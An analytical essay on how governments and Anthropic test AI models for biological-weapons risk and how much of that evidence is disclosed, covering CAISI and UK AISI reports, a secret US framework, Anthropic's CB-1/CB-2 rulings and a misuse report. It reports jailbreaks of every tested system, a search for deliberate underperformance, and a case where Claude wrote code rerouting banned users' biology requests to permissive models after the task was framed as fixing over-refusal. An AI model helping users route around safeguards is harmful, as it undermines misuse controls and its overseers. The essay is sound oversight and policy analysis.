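Both institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that either model was safe to release, and expected users to find better techniques than the institutes had found in the time available. The US institute tested research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it said it was still unsure how the model's abilities would translate into real-world risk, partly because it had no data from laboratory trials.

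Outsiders could repeat most of the American biology test on the Claude model that Anthropic released, because the LAB-Bench questions were public and the report listed the software. The government's special access therefore did little more than let it test earlier. Ho and Berg also rated LAB-Bench well below SecureBio's virology test. The British institute may have run a more relevant test, but outsiders can't tell.

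Publication also let people argue about the results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, found them alarming because Claude could match or beat experts at interpreting DNA and because publicly known methods usually defeated its safeguards. It compared the situation to biologists offering to help terrorists design a virus. The center did not mention that Claude was weaker than the experts on three of the five sets of questions, or that the American institute had not tested weapons knowledge. Officials may fear such readings, but anyone with the report could correct them.

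### Better access since May 2026

The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to NIST's press release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI made similar agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that these continue on updated terms.

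NIST says that developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the government can take part through a task force. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

As described, this is a large improvement on 2024, because testers in a classified setting could ask a model without safeguards directly about weapons. But NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations covered biology, and the government's main worry that spring was hacking. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the White House began to rethink its hands-off approach after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too good at finding software flaws to release publicly. The same article quotes Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, who wrote that CAISI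 would need to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with".

Within a week, the Commerce Department had removed even the announcement listing the companies from the government's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the department gave no explanation, and that neither it nor the White House immediately answered questions about the removal. The announcement contained no test questions or results, so it is hard to see how removing it could have reduced any hazard.

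### A framework that the public cannot read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the order lets officials classify the tests used to decide which models are "covered", and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) make that decision. The NSA specialises in communications and computer security. Its director can consult biologists elsewhere in the government, but the public would not know what they advised.

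A White House official told Axios that the framework was finished by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" and leaves out open models. Government review adds more for closed models because outsiders have more trouble testing them, but a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after a mistake, which is a good reason to review it before release. The administration was already considering whether to add open models, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

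The White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that this left American allies, researchers and other companies guessing about its contents. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its release.

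Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for them on 1 September. Later that month it narrowed its request to a few essentials, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the models. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists among them a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within the government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports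 that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

Some of those seven pages may well deserve protection, but the government made the much stronger claim that it could not separate out any part for release. This implies that even a sentence naming the kinds of risk the framework covers would be too sensitive, although officials had already described the framework to reporters in general terms. American law allows a judge to read withheld records in private, so the government's reasons may still get an outside check.

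Without the text, the public does not know whether the government reviews biological risks under the framework, what result would make a model "covered", or what a developer must do after a bad result. OpenAI also kept its criteria for gpt-oss private, but it published the scores it had compared with them.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI has published only a handful of its evaluations. Three reports from 2026 assess named models, all from Chinese developers. Only the report on GLM-5.2 deals with biological misuse, and it covers only whether the model refuses to help.

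| Model | Report published | What CAISI tested | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May | Hacking, programming, science, reasoning, mathematics | General science questions only |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 July | General ability, hacking, safeguards | Whether it blocks sensitive questions |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | 23 July | Hacking | None |

CAISI's report on DeepSeek is a good example of an independent re-test. By DeepSeek's own figures, its model was roughly level with leading American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the model and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to show that it had set the model up properly. It also chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on. These precautions make it less likely that the disagreement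 came from a faulty setup or from tests picked to make DeepSeek look bad.

The eight-month gap is not a measure of dangerous biology, however. CAISI combined the results into a single ability score for each model, using the formula

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where p is the chance that a model completes a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. Hacking, programming, science, reasoning and mathematics all count equally towards θ. On the two science tests, DeepSeek V4 was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 74% against 79% and 90% against 96%. It was much further behind on CAISI's private programming test, with 44% against 78%. The overall gap may therefore exaggerate how far DeepSeek lags in biology, although strong models may also bunch together on the science tests because few hard questions remain.

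In its summary of the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI (2026) says the model blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in its comparison. This matters for people who use the model through its developer's service. But GLM-5.2 has open weights, and CAISI notes that anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, so the refusal rate is a poor guide to the risk from a determined user.

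CAISI may have an innocent reason for its choice of models. Anyone can test an open-weight model without promising its developer confidentiality, whereas American companies hand over unreleased models under agreements. But CAISI can still publish some results on American models. It used several of them for comparison in these reports, and it gave GPT-5.5's score on a hacking test as 71%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes tested closed American models for that study with some of their safeguards switched off. CAISI could publish comparable overall scores for biology without revealing any test questions.

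### Thirty models without names

UK AISI has published much more about biology, but without naming the models it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute says it wanted to show trends, not to compare companies. It also withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

UK AISI reports that the best models beat experts by up to 60% on its open-ended biology questions and by almost 90% on biology troubleshooting. These percentages are relative to the experts' scores of 38% and 44%, which implies top model scores of about 61% and 83%. In mid-2025, models also outperformed experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from photographs, but they still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from beginning to end.

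UK AISI adds that a model first beat experts at troubleshooting in mid-2024, and that every leading model it was testing by late 2025 could do so. This seems to conflict with one of OpenAI's main arguments about gpt-oss, which was that both gpt-oss and o3 had fallen short of experts on two troubleshooting tests. The tests were different, so OpenAI and UK AISI could both be right. If UK AISI published o3's score on its own test, readers could at least see whether the tests gave conflicting results for the same model. UK AISI has probably tested o3, but it does not say whether it has.

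UK AISI also ran an uplift study on writing protocols for viral recovery, which means obtaining live virus from its genetic material. People without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol if they had AI as well as the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. That does not make them 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the effect on p depends on how many people succeed without AI. UK AISI gives the ratio but not the success rates behind it. Here is what it would mean for three possible starting points:

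| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI (4.7 times the odds) | Range (2.8 to 7.9 times) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 20% | 54% | 41% to 66% |
| 50% | 82% | 74% to 89% |

Any of these would be a substantial effect, and even the bottom of the interval is well above 1, so chance is a poor explanation. But writing a protocol is only part of the work, and in Active Site's trial, novices with AI were no more likely than novices without it to complete a closely related set of tasks in a real laboratory.

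UK AISI has also run laboratory studies. It says that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This seems to conflict with Active Site's trial, where the heaviest users did no better with their cell cultures. The British result might reflect better models or easier tasks, or the keenest participants might have both used AI more and worked harder. UK AISI does not say how many novices succeeded, or how many would have succeeded without AI. It hopes to publish more of these results, which would be more useful than another set of test scores because few laboratory trials exist.

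Leaving out names also hides differences between companies. UK AISI found ways to defeat the safeguards of every system it tested. Getting answers to forbidden biological questions took an expert ten minutes with one leading system and more than seven hours with another, released six months later. A government department choosing between the two would want to know which was harder to defeat. An attacker would also want to know, which is a good reason to keep the name secret until the developer has fixed the weakness. That reason is weaker once the weakness is fixed or the system has been withdrawn.

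Even UK AISI does not always get the best access. It says it may underestimate what models can do because it often cannot train them further and does not give them as much computing power as they could use. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss. UK AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but its method could only catch a model that reasoned openly about underperforming.

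### The case for secrecy, and its limits

A government institute has clear advantages as a checker because it does not sell the model or depend on the developer's fees. The DeepSeek report shows that it can contradict a developer. Secrecy can also improve the test, because testers can ask about specific obstacles to making a weapon. Classified tests might also draw on what the government knows about foreign weapons programs or gaps in its own defences.

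These are good reasons to hide the questions and answers, but withholding model names and overall results needs another justification, because SecureBio also hides its questions and still publishes named models' scores on a test about especially dangerous pathogens. A developer can fairly ask an institute to keep quiet about an unannounced model, but that reason no longer applies once the model is released. Withholding results would not stop an attacker from identifying the most helpful model, because SecureBio and the developers already publish enough for that. The best remaining argument is that a score on a classified test could reveal what the test was about, which could justify withholding some results, but hardly every biology result on every American model.

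Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by The Daily Signal, makes a similar distinction about the American framework. He accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the test but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works". The administration's defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing. The second reason is weak, because the government could publish the framework and revise it later.

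The institutes also have interests of their own. CAISI needs developers' cooperation, and NIST describes it as the industry's main point of contact in the government. Its work is also supposed to help the government understand international competition in AI. A damaging report on an American model could end CAISI's access and help a Chinese rival. This doesn't show that CAISI has softened a result, but outsiders can't rule it out while the results are secret.

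In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues that the administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies that restricted the use of their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the administration, so this is one side's case. But secret rules would make favouritism hard to detect under any government, and would make accusations of it hard for an honest official to disprove.

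Secrecy can also hide disagreements inside a government, like the one over Iraq's aluminium tubes, in which other agencies overruled the nuclear experts. If CAISI's biologists thought a model was dangerous and their superiors disagreed, the public might hear only that the government had tested it. The developer could truthfully say the same, and readers would not know whether the testers agreed with its conclusions.

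A false official reassurance would be riskier today than in 2003. A single foreign intelligence service controlled access to Curveball, whereas several organisations may have access to the same AI model. Besides the developer, SecureBio or UK AISI may have tested it, and anyone can at least question the public version after release. An American official who called a dangerous model harmless could not count on all of them to stay silent or agree. This protection is weakest for models that companies keep for internal use, some of which CAISI has tested.

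The institutes could tell the public much more without publishing anything dangerous. For each model, they could give the dates of the test, the kind of access they had, and whether they tested biology. They could also say whether they agreed with the developer that the model was above or below its capability threshold. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no answer. UK AISI says it already compares models with developers' thresholds, so it may only need permission to publish its answer.

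## Anthropic's rulings on chemical and biological thresholds

The American and British institutes keep most of their biology results secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes long accounts of its own tests, but outsiders can seldom check them. Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic decides whether each model has reached a capability threshold and which safeguards it needs. In May 2025 it decided that it could not rule out a biological danger from Claude Opus 4. In September 2026 it ruled that a far more capable model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached a higher threshold. Outsiders have more reason to check the 2026 ruling, because if it was wrong, a dangerous model may have too few safeguards, whereas too much caution in 2025 would have wasted some money and annoyed some users.

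### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It described this as a precaution. The model had done so well in tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In one of those tests, people in groups of eight to ten planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group with only the internet. Since the internet group averaged 25%, the Opus 4 group must have averaged about 63%.

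Anthropic based its ASL-3 decision on this result together with questioning by experts, virology tasks and several other tests, all covered in its *System card* (2025). *How to solve AI biosecurity* treats the result as enough to trigger ASL-3, but 2.53 is only about half the fivefold increase Anthropic had set as its mark for significant additional risk.

The ratio is also less precise than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had nine people and that individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If s is the standard deviation, n the number of people per group, and m₁ and m₂ the two averages, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

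(s/√n) × √(1/m₁² + 1/m₂²) = (20/3) × √(1/25² + 1/63²) ≈ 0.29.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would then run from about 1.4 to 4.4. Most of this uncertainty comes from the internet group, because its low average is the ratio's denominator. Readers therefore need to know at least as much about the people without Claude as about those with it, including how skilled they were and how hard they tried.

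A score of 63% is hard to interpret without the marking scheme. If the markers gave separate points for each part of a plan, someone could earn 63% and still leave out an essential step. If most of the points were for the hardest steps, 63% would be more alarming. As Ho and Berg complained, Anthropic did not even give the range of possible scores.

Other tests had the same problem. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks, meaning fixed questions that a computer can mark, made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Readers can usually look at sample questions from a benchmark and judge what a score means. Anthropic relied on other kinds of tests more than the other two companies did. These tests can come closer to real misuse than benchmarks do, but the companies disclosed too little for anyone to tell what level of ability a result represented.

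### A threshold that changed

Anthropic now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-funded team could then use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

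The older wording of the novel-weapons threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" such a team. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet give well-resourced groups uplift in making novel weapons. Its next risk report, in August, used the new wording. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the August report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. That suggests its best models may already have met the old threshold.

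One argument for the change is that a good research assistant helps any scientist, so "significantly help" could soon have applied to every leading model, including ones that removed no real obstacle to building a weapon. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering no others. He also argues that companies should need much stronger grounds to loosen a rule when a model is about to reach it. Anthropic could have avoided some of this suspicion, without telling an attacker anything, by giving its verdict under both the old and new wordings.

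### The tests of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards and is for vetted users. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later in the card, it says that nobody can be fully confident of this and that it is treating the model as CB-1 to be cautious. The CB-1 safeguards apply either way, so the CB-2 ruling is the one that matters.

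For each automated test, Anthropic set a score that it would consider notable:

| Test | Relevant to | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221 (average expert) | 0.58 |
| Getting past the checks on DNA orders | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Analysing and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people, then the best of them | Above the 75th percentile |
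| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Score of the protein model ESM-2 used alone | Above ESM-2 |

Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished data for the two CB-2 tests and graded the RNA work. In the RNA test, the 57 people came from the top of the US job market for biologists who use machine learning. One of the model's eight attempts beat all of them at prediction. In the other test, the model evaluated 1,000 altered versions of the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody has measured how well people do on that test.

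Small differences between these scores don't mean much. Anthropic had recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, and the update reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Companies also differ on which score they treat as notable, and OpenAI uses 31% for this test.

The model therefore reached the lower mark on both tests relevant to CB-2. Anthropic regards these tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient", so a poor score could have ruled out CB-2, but a good score could not establish it. Anthropic had to base its ruling on what people found when they worked with the model.

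### What the experts found

Specialists in biology and chemistry used the model to develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights worthy of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and a third chemist gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, but the experts rated the scenarios they produced with it as largely feasible.

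Anthropic concluded that four weaknesses kept the model below CB-2. It seldom produced a new idea and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them. It sometimes misreported what published studies had found. It also gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses, and plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space. Users who knew enough to question the model caught many of these errors, but other users carried them into their plans.

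These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could help a team that already has good judgement but lacks one piece of technical knowledge. The August report used similar arguments about Mythos 5, and thezvi objected that Anthropic was assuming an attacker's problem would be strategy.

A planning exercise run with the consultancy Frontier Design Group gave less support to the ruling. Five teams, each pairing a biologist who had a doctorate with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist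 teams on every measure. The organisers concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

That sounds close to what CB-2 describes, but five teams are too few to show much. If specialist knowledge made no difference, a generalist team would come top 60% of the time, because three of the five teams were generalists. If it made a moderate difference, graders could easily miss it. The exercise was also about defence and ended with a written plan. Anthropic describes no team working without the model, so nobody can say how much the model contributed. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without it, but people are often bad at judging how much AI helps them.

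The experts also generally worked with an earlier helpful-only version, not the final model. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the ruling. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, which gives the ruling some support, but testing a weaker version biases the result in a company's favour when the company claims that a model cannot do something.

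Anthropic limited the harm a mistake could cause by giving Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biological safeguards as Mythos 5. These safeguards go beyond those on weaker models.

### What the critics wanted

Outside critics who studied the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they objected that the ruling depended too heavily on the opinions of a few people. Some of the exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons.

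The formula for a model that fails every attempt at a task also applies when no expert gives a model the top rating of 4. If a share p of all qualified experts would give it a 4, the chance that n randomly chosen experts all rate it lower is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, p could still be as high as 28% when nine experts all rate it lower, or 63% when three do. Anthropic did not choose its experts at random, and they gave reasons as well as numbers, so their evidence is worth more than this calculation implies. But one capable team would be enough to misuse the model, and that team might be better at getting help from it than the people on a small panel.

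The critics also thought Anthropic might have underestimated the model in the RNA test. The people in that test had two to three hours. The model had two hours of computer time for running its tools, a high-end chip and an allowance of one million tokens. The critics priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had received 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At those prices, however, the people's time would be worth $300 to $750, which is 6 to 15 times the cost of the tokens, leaving out the cost of the chip.

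Anthropic's own results suggest that more resources might have helped. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure in a variation of the test that allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. It is unclear whether the bigger budget or the example reports made the difference. A higher score would probably not have changed the ruling, because this test does not measure the weaknesses that Anthropic cited.

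Their most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although the same system card included METR's findings from testing the model's ability to do AI research. Outsiders did contribute to the biological tests. SecureBio helped write some of them, Dyno scored the RNA work, and independent experts graded the planning exercise. But Anthropic does not report asking any of them whether the evidence as a whole supported the ruling.

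At a minimum, the critics wanted an outside assessor to see all the private data behind a ruling, question the company and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as a description of how this could work. This review would need no new experiments, so an assessor could do it for each major release.

### What METR learnt from private evidence

METR has done this kind of review on another part of Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the relevant automated tests were uninformative because the model did too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher.

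METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how much a reader could miss. Anthropic had already disclosed that five of the 16 first gave more worrying answers and that it had gone back to them to clarify what they meant. METR learnt from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. "None" was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

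METR also saw the questionnaire. Its most reassuring answer was that the model had less than a 50% chance of reaching the threshold within three months, even with modest improvements to its supporting software. Employees who thought the chance was 1% would have chosen the same answer as those who thought it was 45%. The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers, because it asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. METR found no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of those conversations.

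METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's report did not show it. METR's own conclusion drew on its tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a field of research. Similar reasoning would be much weaker for biological weapons, because a group developing one would try to hide it.

Anthropic gave METR an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring of research speed, and answers to questions. The formal review ran from 6 March to 27 April 2026, long after the model's release. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information and veto publication, but it did neither. METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the changes METR expected. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. It did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave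 the private evidence out of the public report, and did not review the chemical and biological sections.

### An error that no model test could find

Anthropic's February report rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic said the rating should have been "low" because it had overlooked a gap in its safeguards.

The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters for biological weapons content did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too loosely to stop even an attacker with basic skills. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records of what they would have caught.

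Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did no harm. But if the search missed a dangerous conversation, staff would have read it only if it was among 30 others they chose at random from the safety tests. Anthropic said that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

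SecureBio or a government institute could have tested Opus 4.6 thoroughly without finding any of this. A biorisk rating depends on what a model can do, who can use it, and which safeguards are running. Outsiders can learn about the safeguards only if the company tells them or lets a reviewer look. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, which few outsiders could have discovered. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports, but had not done so when the August report came out.

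### What needs to stay secret

Some of the evidence behind the CB-2 ruling is too dangerous to publish. A transcript of an expert's session with the model would contain a plan for mass harm, the model's advice and the expert's corrections, so it could be more useful to an attacker than the model alone. Even a detailed list of the model's mistakes would show an attacker which advice to distrust. Anthropic therefore describes the mistakes only in general terms.

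Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic says it redacted text from its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerns the danger that Claude might undermine the organisations that use it, if the text might directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Readers of the redacted version cannot tell which reason applies to each redaction. Anthropic could label them, and it already asks the reviewers who see the full text to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

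Much of what readers need would be safe to publish. The table compares what an attacker could learn from various details with what Anthropic disclosed about Mythos 5.1:

| Detail | Use to an attacker | Disclosed for Mythos 5.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios and the model's advice | High | No |
| Specific errors and their corrections | High | Only in general terms |
| Number of experts | None | Three chemists; biologists shown only as dots on a chart |
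| Rating scale | Almost none | Yes |
| Human baseline | Very little | Yes for the RNA and virology tests |
| Notable scores for automated tests | Almost none | Yes |
| Attempts and computing budget | Almost none | Yes for the CB-2 tests |
| How the results combine into a ruling | Very little | Reasons, but no fixed rule |

Publishing a baseline in great detail could be hazardous. For example, separate success rates for each stage of making a weapon might show an attacker the easiest route, whereas an overall average would not.

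The STREAM reporting standard, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows the same approach. It asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, and how they elicited the model's ability. It also asks for the results, the human baseline, and how the developers interpreted them. Developers can leave out details that are too hazardous to publish and still report the rest.

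By that standard, Anthropic's account of its automated tests is fairly good. It gives the notable scores for all of them and, for the two CB-2 tests, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Anthropic says much less about its expert panels, even though the ruling depends mostly on them. It could safely say how many biologists took part, how it chose them, how long they worked with the model, and whether any disagreed with the ruling. Before the next panel meets, it could also publish the ratings that would lead it to rule that a model had reached CB-2.

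## Anthropic's report on five users' biological research

Anthropic's threshold rulings concern what its models can do, but its 154-page report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, makes claims about what people have done with them. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. The evidence is Anthropic's private record of the scientists' conversations with Claude, so an outsider could not check any of it, even with a perfect copy of the model.

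Anthropic published the report because tests can show what a model is able to do, but not that anyone would use it to make a weapon. To its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of such misuse on its own platform. Anthropic does not know what the five scientists intended, so it cannot tell whether these cases were near misses. If they were, they would outweigh any test on SecureBio's ranking of evidence.

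### The five cases

| Subject | What Claude did | Did the filters stop it? | What worried Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Edited research documents | They blocked an earlier grant application | Link to a military research institute |
| Bird flu | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Only on stronger models | Work could lead to a pandemic strain |
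| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | No | State-associated laboratory, hidden access |
| Animal venoms | Helped build a catalogue and design software | Mostly not | State support, possible use as incapacitating agents |
| Toxins | Helped with redesign and progress reports | Mostly not | National program, deliberately vague descriptions |

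The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the job as fixing excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit documents from the chikungunya research, and Anthropic inferred from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

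The headlines of Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, were more reassuring. In three of the five cases, the filters let most or all of the work through. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but the venom and toxin projects concerned new compounds with medical uses, and the orthopoxvirus application was about weakening a virus. Anthropic stopped these users by banning their accounts after Claude had already helped them.

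These admissions make the report more believable, because a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have been unlikely to volunteer that Claude helped someone get around them.

### What Anthropic showed and withheld

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, along with most details of the organisms and methods. For each case, it published a summary and its own interpretation, but no excerpts from the conversations.

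Anthropic says it withheld the names of the scientists and their laboratories for the scientists' safety. It describes them as working researchers and says "we do not assert that they intended harm", so naming them could expose them to harm they may not deserve. Leaving out the methods also avoids an information hazard. Anthropic would also have a security reason not to explain exactly how it linked the accounts, since the operators would learn what to change.

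Anthropic's decision to withhold the countries is harder to judge. In the same report, Anthropic says three of its six conventional weapons cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. But few laboratories work on any particular dangerous virus, so the country and the virus together might identify the people.

Other parts of the report give outsiders much more to check. For a Russian hacking operation, Anthropic names the malicious programs and notes that Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July. Security companies can look for those programs on their customers' computers. The biology cases give virologists no similar starting point.

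### How sure Anthropic is

Anthropic rates its confidence in some of its findings on surveillance. For example, it has "medium confidence" that a contractor rather than a government body ran one Chinese operation, and "high confidence" that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor. It gives no such ratings for the biology cases, where it writes that it "infers", "estimates" or "interprets".

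The bird flu case shows why ratings would have helped. Anthropic says all its evidence points to a research plan in its very early phases. It also thinks the group probably had physical samples of the virus, based on how the researcher labelled some data. It cites the case as evidence that active laboratory programs are developing the skills and materials needed to make more dangerous strains. This could all be true, but much of the last claim seems to depend on those labels, and readers cannot tell how confident Anthropic is in its reading of them.

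Anthropic's overall conclusion, which is more cautious, is that the cases are not evidence that Claude is currently helping to bring about an imminent biological threat. It says they do show that "state actors of concern" are linked to significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. In some of the cases, the link to a state is weak evidence of anything sinister, since governments fund much ordinary academic science.

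Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the others worried it. It also doesn't explain how it chose the five cases, except to call the report's examples the most notable and novel it had found.

### Early readers and public reactions

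At least two outsiders reviewed the report before publication, according to Volz. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

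Both know the subject well, but Volz says they reviewed the report and does not say they saw any conversations. They also went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said of the chikungunya research, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The article does not give any other grounds Weber may have had for calling the scientists weapons developers.

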